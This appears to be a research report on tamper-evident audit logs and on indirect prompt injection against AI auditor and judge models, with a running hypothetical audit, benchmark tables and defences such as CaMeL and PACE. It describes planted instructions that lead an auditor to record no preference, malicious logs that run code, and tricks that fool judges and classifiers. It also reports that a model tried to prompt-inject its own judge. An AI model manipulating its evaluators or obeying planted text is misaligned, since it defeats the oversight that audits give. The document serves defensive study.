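The chain verifier caught 90% of the changes. It missed only those to the final entry, which was one of the ten positions tested and has no later hash to expose a change. The 90% is therefore not a general detection rate for chains. The Merkle trees caught the changes to the final entry because the recorder had saved each entry's hash when it completed the batch. A forger who could replace both the entry and the saved hashes would go undetected unless the root was already public.

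The results confirm that the software does what the mathematics predicts, but they don't show how well it would resist a resourceful attacker. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that entries written after an attacker takes over the machine can't be trusted, and that an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no trace. An owner could also delay publication to gain time to make changes, so somebody has to watch for gaps.

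The added time, storage and expense are unlikely to be an obstacle. The full system took a median of 48 microseconds per entry and increased an entry's size from 272 to 512 bytes. The researchers estimated that publishing the roots for 100,000 entries would cost $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that also checks each tool call before it runs, compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a model typically takes to answer. They made all their measurements on their own tools and haven't yet used them in a complete audit.

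### What Inspect's edit history proves

Inspect's logs contain much of what a checker needs, but they are ordinary files that anyone with write access can change. Inspect saves them to a local folder by default, though users can choose storage from Amazon, Microsoft or Hugging Face instead. UK AISI describes Amazon's storage as more permanent and secure than a local disk, and warns that users can overwrite logs in Hugging Face's storage buckets.

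Engineers often have good reasons to edit a log. If an engineer finds that a fault in the judge turned a 3 into an 8, she can correct the score with Inspect's `edit_score` function. Inspect then keeps the original value, adds the new one with her name and reason, and recalculates the averages. It keeps a similar history of changes to a log's tags and metadata.

This history helps honest colleagues understand each other's corrections, but it gives the vendor little protection. The author's name is only text that the editor supplies. The documentation also explains how to load a log, change it and write it back, which a program can do without using `edit_score`. Somebody could replace the 8 with a 3 this way, and the history would show a single original score of 3. An empty history therefore doesn't prove that nobody edited the log.

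Nian and colleagues rate the integrity of records from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone can change an entry undetected. At level 1, the storage prevents deletion and reordering. Level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds digital signatures that outsiders can check. An Inspect log in an ordinary folder would be at level 0, even if it has a detailed edit history.

The company can improve on this without changing Inspect. As soon as a run ends, the harness can send the vendor a hash of the finished log file. Engineers should make any corrections in a copy, because even a harmless edit or a conversion to Inspect's other file format changes the hash.

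### Logs that can run code

A malicious log could run an attacker's program on the computer of anyone who retries or rescores it, such as the vendor repeating the scoring on the company's logs. UK AISI warns that whoever wrote a log controls every field in it, including the names of the program files that Inspect should use. Retrying a log runs the task, solver and scorers it names, with the log's model address and sandbox settings. Rescoring can also run code that the log names.

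Until recently, some apparently harmless operations carried the same risk. UK AISI changed several of them in October 2026:

| Release | Change |
|---|---|
| 21 October | When a user resumes a set of evaluations, Inspect uses the task's own sandbox, not the one named in the earlier log |
| 28 October | Editing a log, recalculating its averages or recovering it no longer imports files or creates models that the log names |
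| 31 October | Looking up information about a model named in a log no longer starts the software that connects to its provider |
| 31 October | Rescoring no longer imports a file that the log names as a scorer, and it lists what it does load |

Users who need a custom program to recalculate averages can still allow it with the `trust_log` setting. Retrying and rescoring are still safe only with logs from a trusted source.

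A hash chain doesn't protect the vendor from a malicious log, because such a log can have a valid chain. The vendor should open the company's logs on a separate machine without credentials, and use scoring code that it has obtained and read itself.

### Hardware that signs the result

With a hash, the vendor can check that a score hasn't changed since the company published the hash, but not that the score came from the model and rubric named in the report. *Attested execution* can provide evidence of the score's origin. It relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a processor that runs programs in encrypted memory and is designed to keep out even the machine's operator. The processor calculates a hash of the software it has loaded and signs that hash with a key that never leaves the chip. An outsider can check the signature and compare the hash with that of the approved software.

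*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used this for safety benchmarks. The model's owner uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test code and questions, so neither has to show its material to the other. The environment runs the test and signs a statement that links hashes of the model, code and questions to the result. Users can later check that the model they are using is the one that was tested.

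The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on Amazon's hardware, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The same model cost $2.61 on an ordinary processor, and the uncompressed version cost $0.12 on a graphics processor. The prototype handled 1.84 tokens a second, so the 25,000 tokens that each AuditBench auditor could write would have taken nearly four hours, compared with about two minutes on the graphics processor.

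Compression also lowered the share of general-knowledge questions the model answered correctly, from 58.9% for the uncompressed version to 51.4% in the secure environment. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics processors with built-in protection to reduce the extra cost to perhaps five times, although such processors couldn't yet share one large model between them.

Their tests used fixed questions rather than an auditor that plans its own investigation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a design closer to the work of a Petri judge, because its model scores documents against a rubric. The hardware signs a bundle containing the output and hashes that identify the document, model, prompt and rubric. The grant agency publishes hashes of the approved model, prompt and rubric in advance, so it can't later claim that it had always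 meant to use a different rubric. Bicakci hasn't published any measurements of the design.

The logistics company could run an open-weight judge this way. The vendor could then verify that this judge, with this rubric, gave this transcript an 8, but not that 8 was the right score. If the company had given the judge a forged transcript, the hardware would still have signed the score. To attest the assistant's answers, the vendor would have to run the assistant in a secure environment too.

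Both sides must also trust the chip's maker, its firmware and the service that checks the signatures. Bicakci recommends that an independent body maintain the list of approved hashes, because an agency that keeps its own list has a conflict of interest. Researchers have found several ways to attack trusted execution environments. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from different makers, so that each side can choose which one to trust. But this increases the risk of a leak, because an attacker who breaks any one maker's hardware could read the model and the questions.

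### When the company has to delete something

An audit record can contain material that the company shouldn't keep. The auditor may have read a customer's address in the repository, or got the model to give detailed instructions for something dangerous. Deleting the entry would break the hash chain, and a checker couldn't tell the deletion from tampering.

The usual solution is for the harness to store each message outside the chain and put only its hash in the log. The company can then delete the message and leave the hash, so the chain remains valid. It should also record the deletion in a new entry, with the date, the reason and the person responsible.

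Once the company deletes evidence, nobody can check it. A hash can confirm that a surviving copy is genuine, but it can't restore a deleted message. If a finding depends on a message, an independent reviewer should read the message before the company deletes it. For dangerous material, both sides could agree on an institution to keep an encrypted copy under strict access rules.

Short messages, such as a customer's address, are as easy to guess from their hashes as short answer keys, so the harness should add a random string to each message too. The company should delete that string along with the message. Kao's design hashes every field by a fixed rule, so a field with few possible values, such as "approved" or "refused", would be easy to guess unless the designer included something random. The design does prevent another kind of leak by making all records the same size. In an ordinary log,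 an unusually long record can reveal that it contains, say, a medical image.

A company can also delete an entry by encrypting it and destroying the key, provided nobody can calculate the key again. In Agent Flight Recorder, every entry has its own key, which lets the company show an investigator three entries out of a thousand and keep the rest secret. The software calculates these keys from a key for the whole batch, which it calculates from a master secret. Deleting one entry's key therefore achieves nothing, because anyone with the batch key can calculate it again. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that the company has to destroy or replace the batch key. By the same logic, it also has to replace the master secret. Giving every entry an independent random key would make deletion simpler, but the company would have to store many more keys.

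Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys satisfies the EU's data protection law, because that depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining data can still identify someone. Nian and colleagues leave open how to reconcile detailed records with the legal duty to collect as little personal data as possible. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording metadata instead of full text where possible, but the Halden audit needs the exact wording of the conversations. The company can instead remove personal data from the repository copy before the auditor reads it, and hash the cleaned version.

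## How can audited material give instructions to the auditor or the judge?

A record can be complete and unaltered even if the audit went wrong. In the Halden example, the auditor obeyed a repository comment whose author told automated reviewers to record no preference and claimed that management had approved the queue library. Every message in the log is genuine and every hash is correct, but the auditor gave the verdict the comment's author wanted.

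### Why a model can take data for instructions

Ordinary software keeps commands and data apart. If an engineer searches a folder for the word "delete", the search program doesn't delete anything, however often it finds the word. A language model has no such separation. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, write a model's answer as

R = g(I ⊕ C)

where g is the model, I is the instruction, C is the material it has to work on, and ⊕ means joining the two end to end. The model receives one string of text. Anyone who can change C can add a second instruction, and the model has to work out which of the two to follow.

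Developers put markers around the system message, the user's messages and the tool results to help models tell them apart. They also train models to give less weight to instructions in tool results, but this training only produces a tendency, which no software enforces. The markers are themselves text, so an attacker can imitate them inside a tool result to make the model mistake part of the result for a new message from the user.

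An auditor can't protect itself by discarding suspicious text, as many applications can, because that text is its evidence. A human auditor would also want to know whether management had approved Halden's library. The model has to decide how much weight to give the claim that management approved it, while ignoring the request that comes with the claim.

The claim could mislead the auditor even without the request. Geng and colleagues put false statements into documents and had a small open-weight model answer questions from those documents. The model gave the attacker's answer in 81% of cases, compared with 3% when the documents were unaltered. If the repository contained only a false note that management had approved Halden, the auditor might accept it as an innocent explanation for the assistant's choices, and a search for hidden commands would miss it.

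### Six routes into the Halden audit

Security researchers call this kind of attack *indirect prompt injection* because the instruction arrives in material the model reads rather than in the user's request. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) defines it as an attack in which an agent doing an ordinary task reads text that an attacker has influenced and lets instructions in that text affect its messages or tool calls. The attacker doesn't need to break into any system, because the agent uses permissions it already has.

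The most direct route is through the assistant's own replies. If the assistant's third reply contains code with a comment addressed to whoever reviews it, the auditor reads that comment 27 times in a 30-turn audit, because the harness resends the conversation at every turn.

Repository files can also contain instructions, and these needn't be in the code. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for indirect injection, includes attacks planted in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. An engineer who checked only the source code before copying files for the auditor would miss several of these.

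In a standard Petri audit, tool results are fairly safe because the auditor invents them, although it may copy text into them from a real file. Real tools are riskier. If the sandbox installs Halden's package, the auditor may read its documentation and installation messages. Halden wrote these and has a stronger reason than most outsiders to influence this audit.

An auditor that can search the assistant's training data, as one of Anthropic's July 2025 agents could, may find instructions in the documents it retrieves. Much of that data may come from the public web, and a search for "Halden" would return any page written to match it. Malicious documents can also affect a judge if developers train it on them. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, describes an experiment in which poisoning 1% of a judge's training data tripled an attacker's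 score. This isn't prompt injection, because the judge had learned in training to respond to a hidden trigger, but the trigger still has to appear in the text the judge is scoring.

Stored transcripts carry text from one audit into another. Slater and colleagues gave auditors transcripts of a target's past behaviour. They knew of no earlier work that had done so, but Sheshadri and colleagues had already let AuditBench's auditor open the full transcript behind any of the 50 Petri summaries it received. Sheshadri's team chose those 50 by their combined scores for concerning and bizarre behaviour, so a target whose text persuaded the judge to lower those scores could also have kept a transcript from the auditor.

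The auditor's own summaries can hide where an instruction came from. Compaction might turn the comment about management approval into the line "library choice approved, outside the scope of this audit". The auditor would later mistake this line for its own conclusion. A file it opened at turn 4 could then affect what it asks at turn 25, even though the file is no longer in its prompt.

Instructions can reach the judge by all six routes. The judge also reads abandoned branches, so it still sees an instruction after the auditor rolls back the exchange that contained it. *ScopeJudge* (2026), a study of models that approve or block agents' tool calls, measures a judge's exposure as the share of its input that an attacker may control. Suppose the rubric and other fixed text take up 10,000 tokens, and the auditor writes 300 tokens in each of 30 turns. The assistant then writes 44% of what the judge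 reads if each of its answers is 500 tokens long, and 89% if each is 5,000.

A judge that sees only its policy and one proposed tool call has almost no exposure, but it couldn't tell whether the assistant favours Halden. The share is only a rough guide to risk, since one well-placed sentence may be enough. Layout also affects the risk. In one benchmark that Wang and colleagues examined, the harness pasted the agent's answer into the judge's instructions with nothing to separate them.

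*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public prompt injection competition whose organisers removed the attacker's text from each conversation before passing it to the judge. They could do this because they knew which text was the attack. The logistics company doesn't know which text is an attack, and if it removed the assistant's replies, it would have nothing left to judge.

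Many audits also use the same model as auditor and judge. The Petri audits in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), for example, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both. A text that misleads the auditor then has a good chance of misleading the judge too.

### Who wrote the text, and why it matters

An outsider, the assistant, or an engineer who wasn't thinking about the audit could have written the comment about Halden. The damage to the verdict may be the same in each case, but the company should draw very different conclusions depending on who wrote it.

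If a Halden employee planted the comment, the company has a security problem in its repository and has learned nothing about the assistant. If the assistant wrote it to influence its own audit, that is a more serious finding than a preference for one supplier. If an engineer wrote it two years ago for another review tool, nobody did anything wrong, but the audit is still invalid.

Software projects often contain innocent instructions, such as files written for coding agents and notes that reviewers should skip generated code. An auditor that runs the code may need to follow the project's installation guide, so it can't disregard every instruction it finds. In INFUSE, Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5 often mistook planted instructions for requirements of the task and carried them out along with the work the user had asked for.

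Audits can also generate hostile text themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the auditor followed a seed instruction for jailbreaks to disguise a harmful request, for example as role-play or with a claim of authority. The judge then read the disguised request. Under its rubric, the disguise didn't excuse a target that had complied, but a rubric can't guarantee that the disguise won't affect the judge.

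It can be hard for the judge to tell who wrote a piece of text. If the assistant quotes a repository comment that contains an instruction, the judge sees that instruction in the assistant's reply. An engineer can search the log for the first place the text appears. If that is a file or a tool result, the assistant probably copied it. If it is the assistant's reply, the assistant may have written the text for a reviewer, or it may have picked up the phrase in training.

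A target model has a reason to address its auditor only if it suspects it is being audited. Anthropic found evidence that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to a limited group, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. In most of those transcripts the model made no apparent attempt to influence anyone, but its suspicion shows that some targets are in a position to try.

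### Five kinds of harm, and what the log shows

An instruction that reaches the auditor or judge can harm the audit in several ways, some of which are much easier to detect from the log than others.

| Harm | What it could look like in the Halden audit | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| A changed verdict | The judge gives a 2 where it would have given an 8 | The planted text and the score, but not whether one caused the other |
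| A skipped line of inquiry | The auditor never asks about the two free libraries | No event at all, so an engineer has to compare the log with the plan |
| A misused tool | The auditor overwrites a file in its working copy | The call, its arguments and any approval |
| A leaked secret | The auditor puts a password from the repository into a message to the assistant, which sends it to the vendor | The message, provided the secret left through a channel that the harness records |
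| A false account | The auditor reports five tested projects when it tested two | The two real tests, which contradict the report |

Narrow permissions limit tool misuse and the loss of secrets, but they do little about the other three harms, because an auditor that can only write text can still write the wrong conclusion.

Even with a perfect record, it is hard to prove that an instruction in the audited material changed the verdict. Petri's judge doesn't have to justify a score of 1, so an instruction that lowered the supplier preference score to 1 would also remove the explanation that a reader might have found strange.

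The attacks that Geng and colleagues tested included false messages about expired subscriptions, exhausted quotas and failed databases. An auditor that believed such a message might abandon its questions about Halden. The log would then appear to show an ordinary technical failure, and an engineer in a hurry might accept that explanation.

### How often attacks on agents succeed

The newest rates vary widely between models. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, launched a public tracker in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report its results. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives rates from an earlier Gray Swan test in July.

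| Model | Attacker succeeded within 15 attempts | Results from |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | December 2026 |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | December 2026 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | December 2026 |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | December 2026 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | July 2026 |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | July 2026 |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 16.5% | July 2026 |
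| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | July 2026 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | July 2026 |

The gap between 2% and 94% is clearly meaningful, but the gap between 2.0% for Opus 5 and 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon is not, because the July and December tests may have used different attacks. A company that picks an open-weight auditor to make its runs repeatable may get one that is much easier to mislead.

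A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the second figure would be about 38%, so some scenarios are probably much easier to attack than others. That would make a single average a poor guide to any particular audit. The number of attempts depends on the attacker. A Halden employee who plants one comment gets no feedback and perhaps no second chance, while a target can try different wording in each of its 30 replies.

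The success rate of prompt injection also depends on what the agent is reading. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8, before additional safeguards, succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, while the rate in a browser was about 31%. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 4.8's successor, Opus 5, succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Zero successes in 129 independent cases would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%, and the result applies only to attacks like those tested.

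TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resisted attacks in the chat itself better than attacks through tools and outside content. An auditor constantly reads outside content, so the success rate of attacks through that content is more relevant than the rate for chat attacks.

INFUSE, from October 2026, is closer to an auditor's working conditions, though many of the models it tested are already old. Nguyen and colleagues gave 19 models 40 long tasks, such as debugging a program or deploying a system, and planted 56 attacks in the working environment. The attacks tried to make the agent do something plainly harmful, such as sending out login keys or adding a back door. On average, 19.6% of the attacks succeeded according to a judge model, and 15.4% according to fixed checks on files and network requests.

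GPT-5 followed the planted instructions in 26.3% of runs and still completed the user's task in 94.3% of them, so a user who looked only at the finished work would usually have been satisfied. Claude Haiku 4.5, the auditor in AuditBench, followed them in 8.4% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but only because a cost limit cut many of its runs short. No model refused outright in more than 1.0% of runs.

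These rates depend heavily on the harness. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of task and attack that had succeeded in their own simple harness and repeated them in two commercial coding tools. Only 102, or 22.4%, succeeded again. Part of that drop may be chance, because an attack that worked once wouldn't work every time even in the original harness. But the models' ranking also changed, so the company can't assume that the safest model in INFUSE would be the safest auditor in Petri.

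Attacks can succeed much more often when they only have to change what a model writes. Geng and colleagues had models answer questions about a passage that contained an extra request, written without special tricks, for example to promote a product or include a suspicious link. GPT-5 complied 70% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 83% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 31%. All three are older models now. GPT-5's rate in INFUSE was 26.3%, but the two tests differ in several respects, so the gap doesn't have a single explanation. Still, recording "no preference" is more like adding a favourable sentence about a product than like stealing a login key.

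### Successful attacks that the final reply doesn't mention

A person who reads only the auditor's final report may never learn that an attack succeeded. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) measured how often this happens with agents that do banking, travel and office tasks in a simulated environment. The study tested four models, all old by late 2026, on 949 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task. Another model then judged whether the agent's final reply revealed the attacker's task.

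Lee and colleagues designed an attack that directs the agent back to the user's task once it has done what the attacker wants.

| Model | Attack succeeded | Succeeded and stayed out of the final reply |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8% | 38.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.5% | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 23.8% |

Between 47% and 80% of the successful attacks therefore left no sign in the reply. Success alone doesn't explain this, because an older kind of attack, which imitates the markers between messages, succeeded nearly as often on Llama (32.1%) but stayed hidden in only 2.6% of cases.

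Lee and colleagues explain the difference by what the agent does last, since these agents tend to describe their most recent action in the final reply. In 2,087 successful runs of earlier attacks, the agent went back to the user's task after the attacker's action in about 68% of the hidden cases, while about 71% of the visible cases ended right after that action.

By that logic, an auditor is unlikely to report reliably on what happened to it. If it follows a planted instruction at turn 8, it does 22 more turns of ordinary work before writing its report. Lee and colleagues tested only short, single-request tasks, so nobody knows whether the pattern holds for a long audit. The log records the tool calls, so a reader can check them instead of relying on the auditor's account.

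### What studies of attacked judges found

The published success rates for attacks on judges are mostly of historical interest, because the studies tested older judges than the ones companies use now. Al Masoud and colleagues collect the main results. In one study, appending a phrase of two to five tokens to a text raised the judge's score regardless of the text's quality, with success rates up to about 70%. In another, researchers used a mathematical search to find text that made the judge select the attacker's answer, and succeeded between 89% and 99% of the time. In a third, which compared several attacks, average success rates were between 50% and 68% on open-weight judges and between 27% and 44% on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. In that study, a simple instruction to override the rubric worked better than an elaborate one.

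Judges that scored each text separately, as Petri's does, were easier to manipulate than judges that compared two texts. Rewording the prompt alone changed a judge's resistance to manipulation by up to 40 percentage points, so two companies that use the same judge with different rubrics may differ greatly in how vulnerable they are.

Most of these attacks tried to raise the score of a poor answer. On most of Petri's dimensions a high score is bad, so an attack that hides a target's bad behavior would have to lower the score. Researchers tested something closer to this on safety classifiers by inserting emojis into unsafe text so that the classifiers split its words differently. One classifier, ShieldLM, went from flagging 71.9% of the unsafe text to flagging 3.5%. The emojis contain no instructions, so a judge trained to ignore instructions could still fail.

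In a more recent case, INFUSE used GPT-4o-mini to decide which attacks had succeeded, and Nguyen and colleagues compared its decisions with those of human reviewers. Agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.53 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), and the judge tended to miss successful attacks. A committee of three models reached 0.92. The judge read transcripts that contained the planted instructions, so those instructions may also have affected it and caused some of its misses, although ordinary misreading by a weak model would look the same.

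### The missing test on an alignment auditor

There seems to be no published experiment in which a target, or a file in its project, tried to give instructions to an alignment auditor such as Petri. The nearest case comes from Anthropic's own use of early versions of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was working on a coding task and knew that a judge model would accept or reject its solution. The judge rejected the solution several times, partly for good reasons and partly because of an error in the harness. The model then tried a simple prompt injection against the judge, and called it a prompt injection in its reasoning.

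Anthropic saw fewer than ten such cases, none in the final version, and considered this attempt very unlikely to fool most models. The case shows that a model can try to manipulate its judge without anyone asking it to, but not that the assistant would do so in the Halden audit, where it would receive no scores and nobody would have told it about a judge.

Some conclusions about other agents and judges also apply to auditing. An auditor is an agent that reads untrusted text and a judge is a model that scores it, so both will probably follow planted instructions sometimes. Nguyen and colleagues cite the public competition, in which attackers succeeded against all 13 models. Susceptibility probably also varies widely between models, and an auditor's report may leave out an instruction that affected it.

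The rates from INFUSE don't carry over to auditors. An auditor might do better than the agents in INFUSE, because it can be instructed to expect deception. It might also do worse, because recording "no preference" looks harmless, so a model trained to refuse harmful actions has no obvious reason to hesitate. The lack of reported cases isn't reassuring, because a successful injection in a real audit would produce a clean report, and people rarely investigate those.

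The company could run the missing test on its own auditor and judge. To test the judge, it could take finished transcripts from a test copy that favours Halden and have each one scored twice, once with the comment about management approval and once with a neutral comment of the same length. Any consistent difference in scores would be the effect of the instruction. Testing the auditor requires new runs, because the comment may change which questions it asks. If the auditor normally finds the preference in 60% of runs, the company would need roughly 100 runs with each comment to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 40%.

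## Which defences against prompt injection suit an auditor, and what do they cost?

If the company's test shows that its auditor or judge follows planted instructions, it can make the model less likely to follow them, through training or by marking which text is untrusted. It can also search for planted instructions and remove them, or stop the run when it finds one. Or it can accept that a model will sometimes be fooled and design the system to limit the damage. Only good design offers a guarantee, and that guarantee limits what the model can do without ensuring that what it writes is true. This is a serious limitation for an auditor, whose main product is a written conclusion.

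### Training, markers and filters

The least expensive defences add only a few tokens to the prompt. *Spotlighting* labels text so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted material, and *prompt sandwiching* repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Developers can also train a model to ignore instructions in its data, or filter its input by deleting suspicious passages or rejecting the whole text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that such methods generally depend on learned behaviour, so they offer no firm guarantee.

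Geng and colleagues tested several of these defences on 13 sets of tasks, such as answering questions about a document. They used both a fixed attack and one that adapted to the defence. The results below are averages, mostly from a small open-weight model.

| Defence | What it does | Task score without an attack | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 72% | 99% |
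| SecAlign++ | Trains the model to resist | 58% | 7% | 21% |
| PISanitizer | Removes suspicious text | 74% | 4% | 86% |
| DataFilter | Removes suspicious text | 63% | 22% | 58% |
| DataSentinel | Rejects suspicious text | 55% | 12% | 45% |
| PIGuard | Rejects suspicious text | 72% | 22% | 79% |
| Attention Tracker | Rejects suspicious text | 15% | 0% | 1% |

Attention Tracker stopped nearly every attack, but it also rejected so much harmless text that the model could do little work. PISanitizer stopped the fixed attack almost perfectly without reducing task performance, but the adaptive attack succeeded against it 86% of the time.

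These defences also did badly when the planted text was a false statement instead of an instruction. PIGuard left the attacker's success rate at 81%, the same as without a defence, while PISanitizer reduced it to 67% and SecAlign++ to 58%.

### Why fixed tests flatter a defence

A real attacker can see which attacks fail and try others, but a fixed test uses only attacks written without seeing the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) compared fixed and adapted attacks on spotlighting and prompt sandwiching. Attacks adapted to each defence had success rates above 95%, compared with rates as low as 1% for fixed attacks from a standard benchmark. Human volunteers also found 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching.

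Training a model to resist prompt injection works no better. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained for this purpose. Two fixed attacks succeeded 4% and 7% of the time on average. An attacking model that had practised against it succeeded in 87% of single attempts, and in almost every case at least one of ten attempts worked. The attacker had practised on only 100 examples from one of the 13 datasets, and it could only send text and read the replies.

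The same kind of attacker was less successful against agents at first. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, the best fixed attack on GPT-5-nano worked 2% of the time, while the practised attacker succeeded 24% of the time. More varied practice raised the attacker's success rate to 52%. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the attacker hasn't practised enough.

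Other studies report similar results. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites one study whose adaptive attacks bypassed 12 defences and another whose attacks bypassed all eight it tested. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker used more than 20,000 attacks to try to extract secrets from models in nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. The only one that worked was ordinary code that checked each answer before delivery, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. However, the code could be written to look for specific secrets, whereas no program can be given the correct conclusion of an audit in advance.

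How much this matters to the logistics company depends on who wrote the planted text. An engineer who left an old note for another review tool wasn't trying to get past a defence, so a fixed test gives a fair idea of how well a defence handles such notes. A Halden employee could practise attacks on the auditor beforehand, because Petri is open source and anyone can buy access to many of the models that run it.

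The vendor could also create an adaptive attacker unintentionally by training its assistant to get better audit scores. This training rewards any text that makes the judge give a better score, whether or not the assistant has improved. Yin and colleagues trained their attacker on a similar reward.

### CaMeL plans before it reads

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, presented in 2025, uses one model to plan and another to read untrusted text, because a model that reads such text may be fooled. Willison (2025) explains the design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. It builds on a two-model scheme he proposed in 2023.

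Suppose an engineer asks an agent to email the audit report to the security lead named in the repository's contacts file. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. The planning model receives only the engineer's request. It writes a short program that opens the file, gets the address and sends the report.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores the file's contents in a variable that the planning model never sees.
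3. A reading model without any tools finds the address in the file. It has to return an email address and nothing else.
4. The interpreter tags the address with its source. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the tags record where a value came from and who may read it.
5. Before the email goes out, a policy checks the tags. The address came from an untrusted file, so the policy can block the email or ask the engineer to confirm.

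Willison's original scheme lacked the tags and the policy check, so a comment in the contacts file could have made the reading model return an attacker's address. The agent would then have sent the report there.

In this design, planted text can't add a step to the plan. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally states the same guarantee for the two-model design, where an injection can't add a tool call but can cause a wrong answer that the plan then uses. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that a reply drafted by the reading model may contain new instructions aimed at whoever receives it.

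The guarantee also has gaps. If the plan sends one of two messages depending on a private file, the recipient can learn something about the file from which message arrives. Tags that follow only copied data don't cover this, because no private text was copied. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes another gap, which arises when a plan fails. CaMeL then tries again outside the part of the system that tracks tags, and the new plan can depend on error messages from the failed attempt.

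CaMeL's overhead is moderate. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which presents a rival defence, found that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) estimates that CaMeL's second model roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that a job involving ten emails can take more than ten seconds. It also reports internal tests in which reusing old plans and replacing some model calls with ordinary code cut tokens and delay by up to half.

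The bigger drawback is that the agent finishes fewer tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, CaMeL completed only 37.5% of a set of banking tasks with its policies on, about half its rate without them. That paper proposes a competitor to CaMeL, so its authors had no particular reason to tune CaMeL.

### PACE ties permissions to where data came from

PACE, from October 2026, lets the agent read and plan as usual but checks each tool call just before it runs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, divide the check into four phases:

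1. The harness freezes the proposed call so that nothing can change it during the check. It traces each argument to its source, such as the user, a file or a web page.
2. It runs two tests. One asks whether secret or untrusted data could reach a harmful action through this call. The other asks whether the user's request authorised the action, including its target and arguments. The harness works out these permissions from the request alone, so nothing the agent reads or writes can extend them.
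3. It allows, changes or blocks the call.
4. It records what happened, so that later checks can trace data through this call.

Li and colleagues compared PACE with CaMeL on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, which has open-ended tasks where some instructions in the material are useful. The table shows attack success for whichever group of attacks worked best.

| Measure | Model | No defence | CaMeL | PACE |
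|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, AgentDojo | GPT-5.6 Luna | 100.0% | 36.1% | 8.1% |
| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.8% | 28.1% | 5.1% |
| | Qwen 3.8 27B | 48.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Tasks completed, AgentDojo | GPT-5.6 Luna | 73.8% | 57.0% | 72.1% |
| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 75.7% | 60.0% | 75.3% |
| | Qwen 3.8 27B | 62.6% | 35.1% | 59.7% |
| Tasks completed, AgentDyn | GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.8% | 0.0% | 73.6% |
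| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.0% | 3.8% | 63.6% |
| | Qwen 3.8 27B | 63.4% | 0.0% | 60.5% |

CaMeL's attack rates of 28% and 36% are surprising for a system with a guarantee, and they come from the developers of a rival system. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured only 0.2% with CaMeL on their own multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Some of the difference may come from attacks that changed a value inside a permitted call, which the guarantee doesn't rule out. CaMeL's near-total failure on AgentDyn is easier to explain, because a plan written before the agent has read anything can't take account of what it finds.

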